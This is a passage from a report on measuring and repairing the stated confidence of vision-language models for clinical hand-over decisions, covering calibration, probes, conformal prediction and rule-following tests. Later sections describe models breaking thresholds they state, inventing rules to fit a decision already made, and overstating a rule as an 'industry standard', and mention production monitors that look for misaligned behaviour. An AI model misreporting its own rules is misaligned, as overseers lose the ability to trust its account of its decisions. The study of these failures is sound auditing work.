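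The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases as stated confidence rises. For Byun and colleagues' three mid-sized models, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence to 0.04 on both kinds of question, far below what any prompt achieved. The remaining error was about 0.10 when they used groups with equal numbers of answers, a stricter check for models whose stated confidence clusters near 100%.

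Platt scaling didn't change any model's AUROC, and isotonic regression barely changed it. On yes-or-no questions, the stated confidence of the three models had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60 both before and after Platt scaling. If a vendor advertises a low ECE after rescaling, that figure may therefore not help anyone find errors.

### Adding a second signal

To change the ranking, the correction needs an input that can separate two answers with the same stated confidence. Byun and colleagues used a *hallucination score*. They drew ten answers with the original image and ten with a slightly altered copy, grouped answers with the same meaning, and contrasted the two sets to measure how widely the meanings scattered. A high score suggests that the image doesn't support the answer. The formula gains one term:

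corrected confidence = σ(*a* × stated confidence + *b* × hallucination score + *d*)

For InternVL3-8B on open questions, the fitted values were about 10.5 for *a*, −0.84 for *b* and −8.62 for *d*. With these values, an answer with a stated confidence of 95% gets a corrected confidence of 79% if its hallucination score is 0, and 63% if it is 1. The correction raised the AUROC of this model's stated confidence from 0.61 to 0.74. Across all eight models, it raised the AUROC of stated confidence on open questions by an average of 0.10.

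On yes-or-no questions, the hallucination score helped little. The formula fitted for LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave almost the same result whatever confidence the model stated. With a hallucination score of 0, it converts a stated 0% into 55% and a stated 100% into 61%. Using the difference between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the second input, instead of the hallucination score, gave a higher AUROC for all three mid-sized models, but not every system gives access to those probabilities.

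### Training the model to state better figures

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, retrained the model itself. They took 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, and prepared four versions of each, with the real image or a black one, and with the original wrong options or ones borrowed from similar questions. The model answered every version ten times. The share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence, and training minimised a weighted sum of four penalties:

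loss = λ × Brier + (1 − λ) × anchor + α × alignment + β × stability

- The Brier penalty is the squared gap between the confidence and the share of right answers.
- The anchor penalty is the squared gap between the confidence and 50%. It discourages extreme figures.
- The alignment penalty compares two versions of a question. If the model is right eight times in ten with the image and three times in ten with a black one, its confidence should fall by 50 points, and the penalty is the square of any departure from that.
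- The stability penalty (a KL divergence) grows as the word probabilities in the model's reasoning and answer move away from those of the original model.

For MedGemma-4B, the chosen λ was 0.2, which gives the anchor four times the weight of the Brier penalty. Taken alone, those two penalties are smallest when confidence equals 0.2 × accuracy + 0.8 × 50%. A question the model always gets right would then receive 60%, and one it always gets wrong would receive 40%. The alignment penalty spreads the figures out again, but the pull towards the middle probably explains why the ECE on new OmniMedVQA questions rose from 0.15 to 0.18 even though the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

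A hospital that wants to find errors should prefer the retrained model despite its higher ECE. SteerConf, a rival method that combines answers to prompts with different degrees of caution, achieved an ECE of 0.05 on the same questions by stating confidence close to the average accuracy, but its AUROC was only 0.69. When Senoglu and colleagues removed the alignment penalty from their own method, the ECE also improved, but the AUROC fell by a fifth. Removing the stability penalty lowered accuracy on two other benchmarks by 11 and 15 points.

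The headline AUROC may make the method look better than it is. MedGemma's accuracy on OmniMedVQA also rose by 10 points, so the training probably taught it about the benchmark as well as about its own reliability. On a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the method had an AUROC of 0.88, while an earlier training method called ConfTuner had an AUROC of 0.86 and a lower ECE.

### DualRead and the image-swap test

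Training can also make stated confidence uninformative. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small vision-language models on medical questions, rewarding correct answers but not accurate confidence. In the runs they examined, one model then stated 100% confidence for 1,060 of 1,061 test questions, and the other did so for all 1,061.

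Their method, DualRead, ignores the stated figure. It freezes the trained model and fits small classifiers to its internal activity at two moments. Just before the first word of the response, only the image and the question can have influenced that activity, so the classifier estimates whether the model can solve the problem at all. After the answer is complete, another classifier judges that particular answer, with help from the parts of the image whose activity most resembles the answer's. DualRead rescales the two probabilities and averages them on the log-odds scale:

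logit(confidence) = ½ × logit(before) + ½ × logit(after), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If the two probabilities are 90% and 60%, the result is 79%. On test questions from SLAKE, the dataset used for training, DualRead had an AUROC of 0.95 for both models, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for the models' stated confidence.

A high AUROC still leaves open whether confidence depends on the image, since a classifier could learn which questions are hard from their wording. Xie and colleagues therefore extended the image-swap test from answers to confidence:

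1. Pair each image with another real image for which the same question has a different right answer.
2. Run the model on both, and keep the cases in which it is right with the original and wrong with the replacement.
3. Score each case 1 if confidence is lower with the replacement, ½ if it is unchanged and 0 if it is higher.
4. Average the scores. A result of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't follow the evidence.

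Suppose a model is asked which lung has fluid around it, and it answers "left" both for a patient with fluid on the left and for one with fluid on the right. Its confidence should be lower for the second patient, because that answer is wrong. On SLAKE, the models' stated confidence scored 0.52 and 0.50, while DualRead scored 0.78 and 0.82. When Xie and colleagues kept only cases where the answer stayed the same, as in this example, DualRead still scored 0.74 and 0.79.

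An auditor can run this test on stated confidence without access to the model's internals. The test requires a set in which the same question recurs with different correct answers, and Xie and colleagues consider fewer than 30 independent images too few for a reliable score.

### Labelled data and new hospitals

| Repair | Labelled data | Access needed | Result on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
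| Rescaling | 100–200 marked answers at most | The stated figure | Can fail when conditions change |
| Hallucination score | 100–200 marked answers, with much of the gain from 10–25 | 20 extra answers per question | Settings fitted on one public radiology set worked about as well on two others |
| Retraining (MedGemma) | 4,000 questions, each in four versions | The model's weights | ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.10 and from 0.66 to 0.18; AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.64 and from 0.49 to 0.51 |
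| DualRead | 4,919 questions on 450 images, also used to train the answering model | Internal activity | Average AUROC on six sets was 0.67 and 0.65 |

The warning about rescaling is based on Ferdous's finding that a correction fitted on clean photographs made overconfidence worse on dark ones. The last two rows show that improvements in ranking, which are harder to achieve, also transfer poorly. Retraining brought confidence closer to accuracy on both unfamiliar benchmarks, but on the harder one, where MedGemma got under a quarter of the questions right, neither retraining nor any rival method ranked answers better than chance.

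DualRead lost most of its advantage outside SLAKE, and its ECE for the Qwen model rose from 0.03 to 0.22. On the same six sets, a simpler classifier of internal activity ranked slightly better than DualRead. The original Qwen model, before reinforcement learning, also ranked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.70, when Xie and colleagues computed its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible figures. The original model answered fewer questions correctly, so the comparison isn't exact, but a hospital might do better to avoid the damaging training than to repair its effects.

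All these results come from public datasets. No published study has fitted any of the four repairs on one hospital's patients and then tested it at another hospital, where the scanners, patients and wording would differ as well as the questions. The safest course is to mark 100 to 200 answers from the new site, refit the rescaling on them, and measure ECE and AUROC on further answers not used in the fitting.

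That many answers may be enough to rescale the confidence scores but not to judge how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. If a system gets 190 of 200 answers right, the AUROC depends on just ten errors, and scores unrelated to correctness could produce an AUROC anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68 by chance. The auditor should keep collecting answers until there are several dozen errors. ECE is also noisy in small samples. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.07.

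Auditors can easily take two further precautions. Several slices from one patient are not independent evidence, so Sabbaghziarani and colleagues computed their margins of error by resampling whole patients. Xie and colleagues kept answers whose stated confidence was missing or unreadable, counted them as 50% confidence and reported how many there were. Dropping these answers could make a system look better than it will be in use.

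### Is a spoken claim the kind of thing to calibrate?

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that calibration is the wrong standard for stated confidence. It holds that calibration suits measurements, such as the probability a model assigns to its answer. The paper considers it a category error to treat "I'm 95% sure" as a measurement, because the statement is testimony, like a witness's report of what they saw. It proposes three norms for trusting such a report: confidence should fall when something undermines the claim (*defeater-sensitivity*), confidence should fit the reasons given, and the words should be consistent with the image.

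The paper describes a small illustrative test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even when mild image degradation weakened the evidence it cited. An average calibration score would show the overconfidence but not the disconnect between the model's confidence and its cited evidence.

Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. They replaced the description of the image in a model's written reasoning with a substantially different one and measured how much its confidence changed. The change was negligible in about 40% of cases for the original model, and in 82% to 90% for the version trained for calibration. Remarks such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the trained model's reasoning, but its confidence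 did not systematically fall after them. Calibration training had apparently made confidence less responsive to what a listener would expect it to reflect.

A model's stated confidence can be treated as testimony and still be checked against its track record. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is making a spoken claim and can give reasons for it, and Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 to check such forecasts. Courts and patients also care how often an expert witness or a surgeon has been right. If 30% of the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are wrong, a radiologist who takes the 95% at face value will recheck too few scans, however well the model's reasons fit its confidence.

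The proposed norms are also measurable. The image-swap test checks whether confidence falls when the evidence no longer supports the answer. Yang and colleagues score their hidden-reasoning test by subtracting the average confidence with all the reasoning hidden from the average with it visible. A score near zero means that the reasoning has little effect on confidence. A larger model trained for calibration had an ECE of only 0.08 but a slightly negative score on this test. The testimony argument therefore gives auditors good reason to add tests, but not to stop measuring calibration.

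Whether stated confidence responds to evidence matters most when conditions change. A calibration score only describes cases like those in the test set. If confidence responds to evidence, it should fall by itself when a lens gets dirty or a scan is blurred. The confidence of Ferdous's small model did not fall in the dark. For a clinic that receives patients' own phone photographs, the auditor should degrade the test images in steps and check that stated confidence falls along with accuracy, even if the expected calibration error on clean images is close to zero.

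## Choosing a signal for handing cases to a person

A hand-over rule sends the cases with the lowest scores to a person, so it needs a score that tends to be lower when the model is wrong. In most of the tests above, the model's stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The main alternatives are answer probability, agreement between repeated answers, *probes* (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) and checks of the image itself.

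### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose a model misreads 200 of 1,000 images, and a hospital has enough staff to reread 300. If the 300 images selected by a signal include 140 of the errors, 60 errors remain in the 700 readings the hospital accepts, a rate of 8.6%. If the signal did no better than chance, the 300 would include only about 60 errors, leaving about 140 in the accepted readings. The error rate would be about 20%, the same as if the hospital accepted every reading.

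The radiologists will make mistakes too. If they misread 10% of their 300 images, the hospital has 90 errors in total with the good signal and 170 with the useless one. Their error rate may be higher than 10%, because a good signal sends them the harder images and because they may follow the model's wrong answer if they see it first.

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the system keeps the model's answer, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. A *risk-coverage curve* shows how the two change together:

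1. Run the system on marked cases and record the signal for each.
2. Sort the cases from the highest signal to the lowest.
3. For each possible cut-off, calculate the coverage and the risk of the cases above it.
4. Plot risk against coverage.

The table extends the example with invented figures for the other cut-offs.

| Images handed over | Coverage | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 | 20% |
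| 100 | 90% | 140 | 15.6% |
| 300 | 70% | 60 | 8.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 25 | 5% |

Rereading the first 100 images catches 60 errors, but going from 300 to 500 catches only 35 more. A hospital that can't accept a risk above 5% needs either a better signal or enough staff to reread 500 images. Every error also counts equally toward the risk, so the auditor should draw a separate curve for dangerous errors such as missed bleeds.

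### What each signal requires

| Signal | Calculation | Access needed | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Average the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer | Token probabilities, which some companies withhold | Almost none |
| Agreement | Ask the same question *N* times and take the share of replies that match the most common one | Permission to repeat the question with random word choice | *N* − 1 more replies |
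| Probe | Apply a trained classifier to the activity at a chosen layer of the network | The model's internals, and marked cases for training | Almost none after training |
| Image check | Measure properties such as brightness and sharpness, and compare them with limits | The image | Almost none |

### Answer probability

In the July 2026 food-photograph tests described earlier, Ferdous compared stated confidence with answer probability in two small models, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which each have about 2 billion parameters. The six kinds of degradation were compression, motion blur, darkness, glare, tilt and lost resolution, each at three levels of severity.

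On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and its stated confidence had 0.49, about the same as guessing. Answer probability reached 0.99 in some degraded conditions, but the highest figures are based on very few errors. The clean set had only one error, so 0.92 means only that the wrong answer had a lower probability than about 92% of the right ones. Severe glare is a better test because it caused 13 errors. In that condition, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.91 and stated confidence had 0.69.

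SmolVLM gave a readable confidence figure in only one of five pilot attempts. Its answer probability scored between 0.54 and 0.96, and in several conditions the score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Answer probability failed as a signal in severe darkness, which Ferdous simulated by cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise. The darkness ruined Qwen2-VL's accuracy and lowered SmolVLM's from 97% to 42%, but Qwen2-VL's average answer probability fell by less than 6 percentage points. The AUROC for answer probability was 0.62 for Qwen2-VL and 0.54 for SmolVLM, neither clearly better than chance. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence did no worse, with an AUROC of 0.68, but it also stayed high. A cut-off chosen on clean photographs would probably have let most of these errors through.

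Averaging token probabilities over a long answer can also hide doubt about the one word that matters. Suppose a ten-token answer reports fluid in the left lung, and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.99. The average is 0.94, although the model is split evenly on which lung it is. Where the answer has a fixed form, the auditor should use the probability of the deciding token alone. Synonyms can make a model appear doubtful when it is certain of a diagnosis, because it may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

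Answer probability can still reveal a change when the answer stays the same. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) altered the things in an image that a question asked about and found that models often kept the same answer even when their internal support for the correct one had weakened substantially.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Agreement is often the only one of these signals about the model itself that is available from a closed commercial system. It fails when a model repeats the same mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all contain that answer in 59% of cases (0.9⁵). Agreement also doesn't show that the model used the image. The model that Felizzi and colleagues tested usually repeated its verdict even when the image was blank.

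Small numbers of samples also produce many ties. With five samples, agreement can take only five values. If 800 of 1,000 cases have full agreement, the hospital can't use the signal to choose which 100 of them to add to the 200 it already rereads. Taking 20 samples gives a finer ranking but needs 20 times as much computation as a single answer, and a safety driver can't wait for them. For open questions, the software must also treat "no fracture" and "intact bone" as the same answer.

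### Letting the model decline

A model could also hand over a case itself, by answering "I don't know". *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests whether 16 VLMs do this when they should, using 1,404 matched pairs made with a physics simulator. In half of the pairs, one video shows how an event turns out, while in the other a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early, for example before tumbling dice settle. The other half keep the same video but change the question to one it can't answer, such as a question about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

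Their score rewards a model only if it answers and declines in the right places:

score = accuracy on answerable cases × max(0, share of unanswerable cases declined − share of answerable cases declined)

A model scores zero if it always declines or never declines. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.292. It declined 49% of the unanswerable cases, but the ones it declined were mostly impossible questions. When the evidence was missing from the video, it declined only 15% of cases with a wall and 25% of cases with a shortened video.

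Telling the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient helped a lot. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason briefly, declined 86% of unanswerable cases, up from 30%, while its refusals of answerable ones rose only from 1.5% to 4.9%. Its score of 0.568 was the highest in the study. But the same instruction made a small Gemma model decline 26% of answerable cases, up from 3%, so an auditor has to measure refusals of both answerable and unanswerable cases before adopting it.

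Adding "unknown" to a list of options is less effective. In *Seeing without Looking*, none of the four models given this option ever chose it when the image was missing.

Software could also search a model's written reasoning for doubts that its answer omits, but it would miss most failures. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 invented answers from each of six models. Among the models that reason before answering, the reasoning behind only 17% to 24% of these answers expressed any doubt.

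### Probes

To train a probe, the auditor runs the model on marked cases and records its internal activity at some layer, which is a long list of numbers *h*. A standard fitting procedure then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that best separate the two groups of cases:

probe output = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is the function used in Platt scaling, so the output lies between 0 and 1. Its meaning depends on how the auditor marked the training cases, and three recent studies marked them differently.

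Pramono and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable cases. They trained each probe on one kind of case and tested it on another, so a probe that had only learned to recognise a wall would fail on shortened videos. Across 12 combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The average was about the same when the only unanswerable cases included were those the model had answered anyway. The model's activity therefore contained information about missing evidence that its answers didn't reflect. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 37 layers for each combination after seeing the test results.

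They also showed that this activity can affect what the model does. While the model answered questions about other, answerable videos, they added the average difference in activity between unanswerable and answerable cases to its activity. Refusals rose from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. This suggests that the prompt largely determines whether the model acts on the information.

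A hospital couldn't use such a probe to find most misread scans. If a tumour is visible and the model overlooks it, the case is still answerable from the scan, so the probe should indicate that no information is missing.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, looked for a different failure, in which a model recognises an object in an image but can't retrieve facts it knows about the object. For example, a model may answer a question about Stonehenge when the question names it, but fail when a photograph replaces the name. They kept only questions for which a model could identify the object and knew the fact. Seven models, the newest being GPT-4V, answered on average 85% of questions correctly from the name and 42% from the image.

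Their probes flagged these failures in a LLaVA model with 93% to 99% accuracy on the controlled question sets. Accuracy was only 64% on OKVQA, a benchmark of more ordinary questions that combine an image with general knowledge. A cut-off on *perplexity*, which rises as the answer's token probabilities fall, was 60% accurate.

A probe trained on three other datasets, used to decide which OKVQA questions the model should answer, had 67% coverage and 39% risk, compared with 58% and 42% for perplexity. The probe was better on both counts, but a 39% error rate is far too high for a clinic. On the other three datasets, the probe had higher coverage and slightly higher risk than perplexity. Those results don't show which signal is better, because any signal can increase coverage by accepting more risk, and only the full risk-coverage curves would allow a fair comparison.

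*Mirage Probes* trained classifiers, called probes, to detect answers that a model would have given without the image. It labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer with the image removed, and image-based if the model instead said it couldn't see anything. On closely matched questions, simple probes were right 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the response text was right 45% to 67% of the time, so the probes probably detected more than wording.

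Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when the probe received the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. This requires running the model twice on every case. The marks also came from comparing runs with and without the image, so some of the improvement may be built into the test. An organisation willing to run the model twice could instead compare the two answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. Matching answers are a reason to check the case but don't prove an error, since the patient's history may support the same diagnosis.

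Probes can transfer poorly to new kinds of data, as DualRead did. An organisation should train a probe only if it has the model's weights and enough marked cases of its own, and it should test the probe on cases from a different scanner or site.

### Turning internal activity into text

A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two language models together. One describes the activity in words, and the other reconstructs the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and by the end of training the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

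The descriptions can contain false details. For example, when a text refers to a historical dynasty, a description may wrongly say that the text mentions a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in production monitors, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The team wants better tools partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which also makes it less useful to search that reasoning for doubts.

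These monitors look for misaligned behaviour, so before using them to hand cases to a person, a hospital would need evidence that they can find misread scans. It would also need a way to turn each description into a number for ranking cases. For now, the descriptions are better suited to helping an auditor investigate why the other signals missed a group of errors.

### Checking the image before the model sees it

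Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs, because both confidence signals failed in severe darkness, but did not test such a check. In the published results, Qwen2-VL got 92% right when the photographs had 30% of their original brightness, and 22% at 15%. This suggests setting a brightness limit between those levels and sending darker photographs to a person.

A limit on motion blur would have achieved much less. The model got 93% right even with the strongest blur, so handing over 100 of those photographs would have caught only 7 errors. The limits should therefore depend on where the model's accuracy falls, not on how bad an image looks to a person. They will differ between tasks, since blur that leaves a plate of food recognisable could hide a hairline fracture.

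Simple measurements are a safer way to check image quality than another VLM. In tests by Khan and colleagues, one VLM reported a fault in nearly every normal set of images. But an image-quality check cannot detect when a model has misread a sharp, well-lit scan. The check should therefore remove unsuitable images first, and another signal should then rank the rest for human review.

### Setting the cut-off

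To choose that other signal, the auditor should calculate every available signal on the same marked cases and compare the risks at the coverage the staff can support. Answer probability is a sensible starting point where the system provides it, because it takes little computation and needs no training. Agreement is the usual fallback for closed systems. The auditor then tests the chosen cut-off on fresh marked cases, because a cut-off tends to look better on the cases used to choose it. If 60 of 700 accepted answers are wrong in that second test, the true risk is probably between about 6.5% and 11%.

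*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It gives each case a set of possible answers instead of one, and works as follows for a system that chooses between diagnoses:

1. Collect marked cases that played no part in building the system, say 199. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model found the truth unlikely.
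3. Choose how often the set may miss the right diagnosis, say 10%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, put every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less into the set. These are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 15%.
5. If the set contains exactly one diagnosis, accept it. Otherwise, hand the case over.

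If the model gives pneumonia 70%, fluid 20% and a normal chest 10%, the set contains pneumonia and fluid, so a radiologist reads the scan. If it gives pneumonia 92%, the set contains only pneumonia and the system accepts that diagnosis.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time if the new case comes from the same source as the 199 calibration cases. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined order, so the chance that it falls within the first 180 is 180/200, or 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the system hands over more cases.

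The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to the accepted cases alone. Suppose the system accepts the 600 of 1,000 cases whose sets contain a single diagnosis. The method allows about 100 misses in total, and if they all fall among those 600, the error rate among accepted cases is about 17%. The sets may also miss far more often for one group of patients, even when the average meets the guarantee. The auditor still has to count errors among the accepted cases, separately for each important group.

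This method depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and Ferdous's dark photographs show how badly it can fail when they don't. With a cut-off calibrated on clean images, most of the sets would probably still have contained a single answer, because the model's probabilities hardly fell even though about four in five of its answers were wrong. A hospital that replaces a scanner should collect calibration cases from the new one, and have a person read all its scans until there are enough.

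## Testing whether the model follows the rule it states

When software hands over every case below a cut-off, it applies the same cut-off each time. A model can also state its own cut-off, for example that it flags a car as too close when the gap is under two seconds, but nothing in its design forces its decisions to follow that rule. If the model does follow it, operators can use the rule to predict decisions on untested cases. Otherwise, a supervisor may stop watching for short gaps that the system lets pass.

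The most thorough test of whether models follow such numbers is the experiment by Nemitz and colleagues with partly coloured drawings.

### The colour-threshold experiment

Nemitz and colleagues asked vision-language models what share of an object has to be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour. They then showed the models partly coloured objects and asked what colour each one was. There is no correct threshold, so a model can fail only by not following the one it stated.

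The researchers took black outlines on a white background and coloured them in small square patches until a set share of the area, from 0% to 100%, had the colour. Each step kept the patches from the step before. They made about 20,000 drawings, of three types:

- objects in their usual colour, such as a red apple
- objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry
- plain shapes such as circles and squares, which have no usual colour

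They tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-9B, and asked for the threshold in four ways:

1. The model sees the drawing and gives both the threshold and the colour in one reply.
2. The model sees the drawing and gives the threshold, then names the colour in a second reply.
3. The model sees the drawing and names the colour, then gives the threshold.
4. The model gives the threshold before it sees any drawing, then names the colour.

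In an online survey, 173 people also named the colours of such drawings, choosing from three options each time. Some gave their threshold at the start and others at the end.

Write *c* for the share of the drawing that has the colour and *t* for the stated threshold. An answer is faithful if it meets either of two conditions:

faithful = (names the colour and *c* ≥ *t*) or (doesn't name the colour and *c* < *t*)

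Every other answer is a *rule violation*, and the violation rate is the share of all answers that are violations. With a threshold of 50%, calling a drawing red when 20% of it is red is a violation, and so is calling it white when 80% of it is red.

### How often the models broke their thresholds

All five models broke their stated thresholds, often by naming a colour when far too little of it was present. They were nearly always faithful on blank and fully coloured drawings and did worst when the colour covered between 20% and 50%. Faithfulness was lowest at coverages well below the stated threshold, so the failures were not limited to borderline cases.

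Nemitz and colleagues' headline result is that GPT-5 mini violated its threshold in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. That figure probably applies only to the worst levels of colouring, because they also count GPT-5 mini among the three most faithful models and report that its faithfulness was about 40% at its lowest, which is a violation rate of about 60%. Their appendix gives the average distance between each model's answers and the answers its threshold required. For GPT-5 mini on objects in their usual colour, that distance was 25 percentage points, so it probably broke its rule in about a quarter of cases overall.

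The table shows these average distances, in percentage points. A model that always followed its threshold would score zero.

| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Plain shapes | Estimates of coverage when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 8 | 6 | Close |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 16 | 15 | Too high |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 17 | 12 | Close |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 22 | 15 | Too high |
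| Qwen 3.5-9B | 33 | 31 | 23 | Too high |

Every model was less faithful to its stated rule on objects in their usual colour than on plain shapes. But the object drawings also contained more line work. Before colouring, lines and grey detail made up about 34% of the average object's area and 14% of the average shape's. To rule out this difference as the cause, Nemitz and colleagues multiplied each drawing's coverage by its share of non-white area and compared only drawings with similar results. In this comparison, the models were still less faithful on objects in their usual colour than on shapes, by 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 25 to 32 for the other four.

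This control may have paired difficult objects with easy shapes. An average object with 30% coverage has a density of 0.30 × 34%, or about 10%, and an average shape needs about 71% coverage to match it, but models did worst between 20% and 50% coverage. People also did worst at middling coverage yet showed almost no gap under the same control, which is some reassurance. The distances in the table should largely avoid the problem, because they come from an analysis that groups drawings by how far their coverage was from the stated threshold. That analysis gives smaller gaps, from 2 points for Claude Opus to 13 for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku. Familiar objects do seem to make models follow their rules less often, but probably by less than 5 to 32 points.

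It is less clear why. A model might call a mostly white apple red because it knows that apples are red, but that can't explain why it calls a mostly white strawberry blue. Nemitz and colleagues suggest that recognising the object is enough to interfere with the rule, whatever colour the object has. Alternatively, the models may treat the white parts of a recognisable drawing as uncoloured paper. Blue would then be the strawberry's only colour, and the models would be answering a slightly different question from the one their threshold applies to.

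### Did the models misjudge the colour?

A model applying a 50% threshold will still break it if it estimates a 35% red object to be 55% red. Nemitz and colleagues therefore asked the models separately what percentage of each object had the colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave estimates close to the true values, while GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen tended to overestimate.

Three of the five models overestimated coverage, so some of their apparent violations may be measurement errors. The best evidence that a model can break a rule it can apply therefore comes from GPT-5 mini, which estimated coverage well but still often named colours that fell short of its own threshold. The paper's general statement that VLMs can estimate coverage accurately is true of only two of the models.

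A model may estimate well when asked directly but use a different estimate when it decides. For one apple that was 10% red, Claude Opus 4.6 put the red area at 10–15% in one run, 15–25% in another and 30–40% in a third.

### Thresholds that change with the drawing

Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful of the five models, changed its stated rule across versions of the test with the same apple. When it saw the apple before stating its rule, it gave a threshold of 30% and called the apple red, in both the one-reply and two-reply versions. In the two-reply version, it had just estimated the red area at 15–25% and described the apple as predominantly white. When it had to name the colour first, it answered "white" and then gave a threshold of 75%, which it described as an industry standard. When it stated its rule without an image, it gave 65% and later called the apple white.

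For every model and every type of drawing, the stated threshold rose as the coloured area grew. Averaged over the four ways of asking, GPT-5's threshold was 3 to 5 points higher for a fully coloured drawing than for a blank one, while Qwen's was 19 to 28 points higher. When Qwen gave the rule and the colour in a single reply, its threshold rose by up to 57 points. This drift disappeared when the models had to state the threshold before seeing a drawing.

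Nemitz and colleagues conclude that the models make up a rule in response to each image instead of retrieving one they already have. The results fit that conclusion, and they also mean that an auditor could get very different answers about the same system depending on when they ask. A threshold given before the model sees any image is at least stable, while one given after the decision is the least useful, because the model can produce one that fits the decision.

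### Were people really more faithful?

People also did poorly when measured in the same way as the models, although Nemitz and colleagues contrast the two and describe people as largely faithful to their rules. Participants who gave their threshold at the start said on average that an object needs to be 60% coloured, but they began naming the colour at about 33%. Those who gave it at the end said 52% and switched at about 26%. Against these stated thresholds, people's faithfulness fell to about 30% at its lowest point, which is worse than GPT-5 mini's low of about 40% but better than Qwen's, which was close to 20%.

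People's faithfulness stayed above 80% only when the researchers replaced the stated thresholds with ones fitted to people's actual choices. The fitted score shows that people decide consistently, not that they describe their rule accurately. For example, someone who says their threshold is 50% but names the colour whenever at least 10% of the drawing has it would get a perfect score with a fitted threshold of 10%, despite badly misstating their rule.

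The models' published scores, however, use only the thresholds the models stated. Fitted thresholds would probably have raised these scores too, because so many of the violations were in the same direction, with the model naming the colour too early.

The researchers defend the allowance by arguing that people overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. Earlier studies found overestimates of 10% to 20%, even in simple displays. But the gap between what people said and did was about 26 or 27 points, so an overestimate of 20 points would still leave about a quarter of it unexplained. The models estimated the coverage of these drawings directly, whereas the argument about people relies on the earlier studies.

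One difference between people and models remains despite these objections. People in both groups switched at about half their stated threshold and made much the same choices for objects and shapes. An operator could correct for such a bias by halving the stated figure. The models' departures from their stated thresholds depended on what the drawing showed, so no single correction would work for all drawings. The practical difference is similar to that between poor calibration and poor discrimination.

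The survey also found that people who had stated a threshold at the start were less willing to name the colour at coverages between 5% and 50% than people who had not yet been asked for one. Stating a rule had apparently changed how they decided. If the same happens with a model, an auditor who asks for the rule and the decisions in one conversation could find better compliance than operators will see in daily use, when nobody asks for the rule first.

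### Policies and promises

Many stated rules contain no number, and two studies of text models have tested rules of this kind. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) examined the rules that four models say they use to decide which requests to refuse. For each of 45 categories of request, a model answered five questions about its policy, such as when it makes exceptions and whether the wording of a request matters. It then received actual requests in new conversations, with no reminder of its answers.

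Across 47,496 responses, consistency between a model's stated policy and its behaviour ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for o4-mini, where 1 means every response fitted the policy. Most violations occurred when a model answered a request in a category where its stated policy was to refuse everything. The models gave the same type of rule in only 11% of categories.

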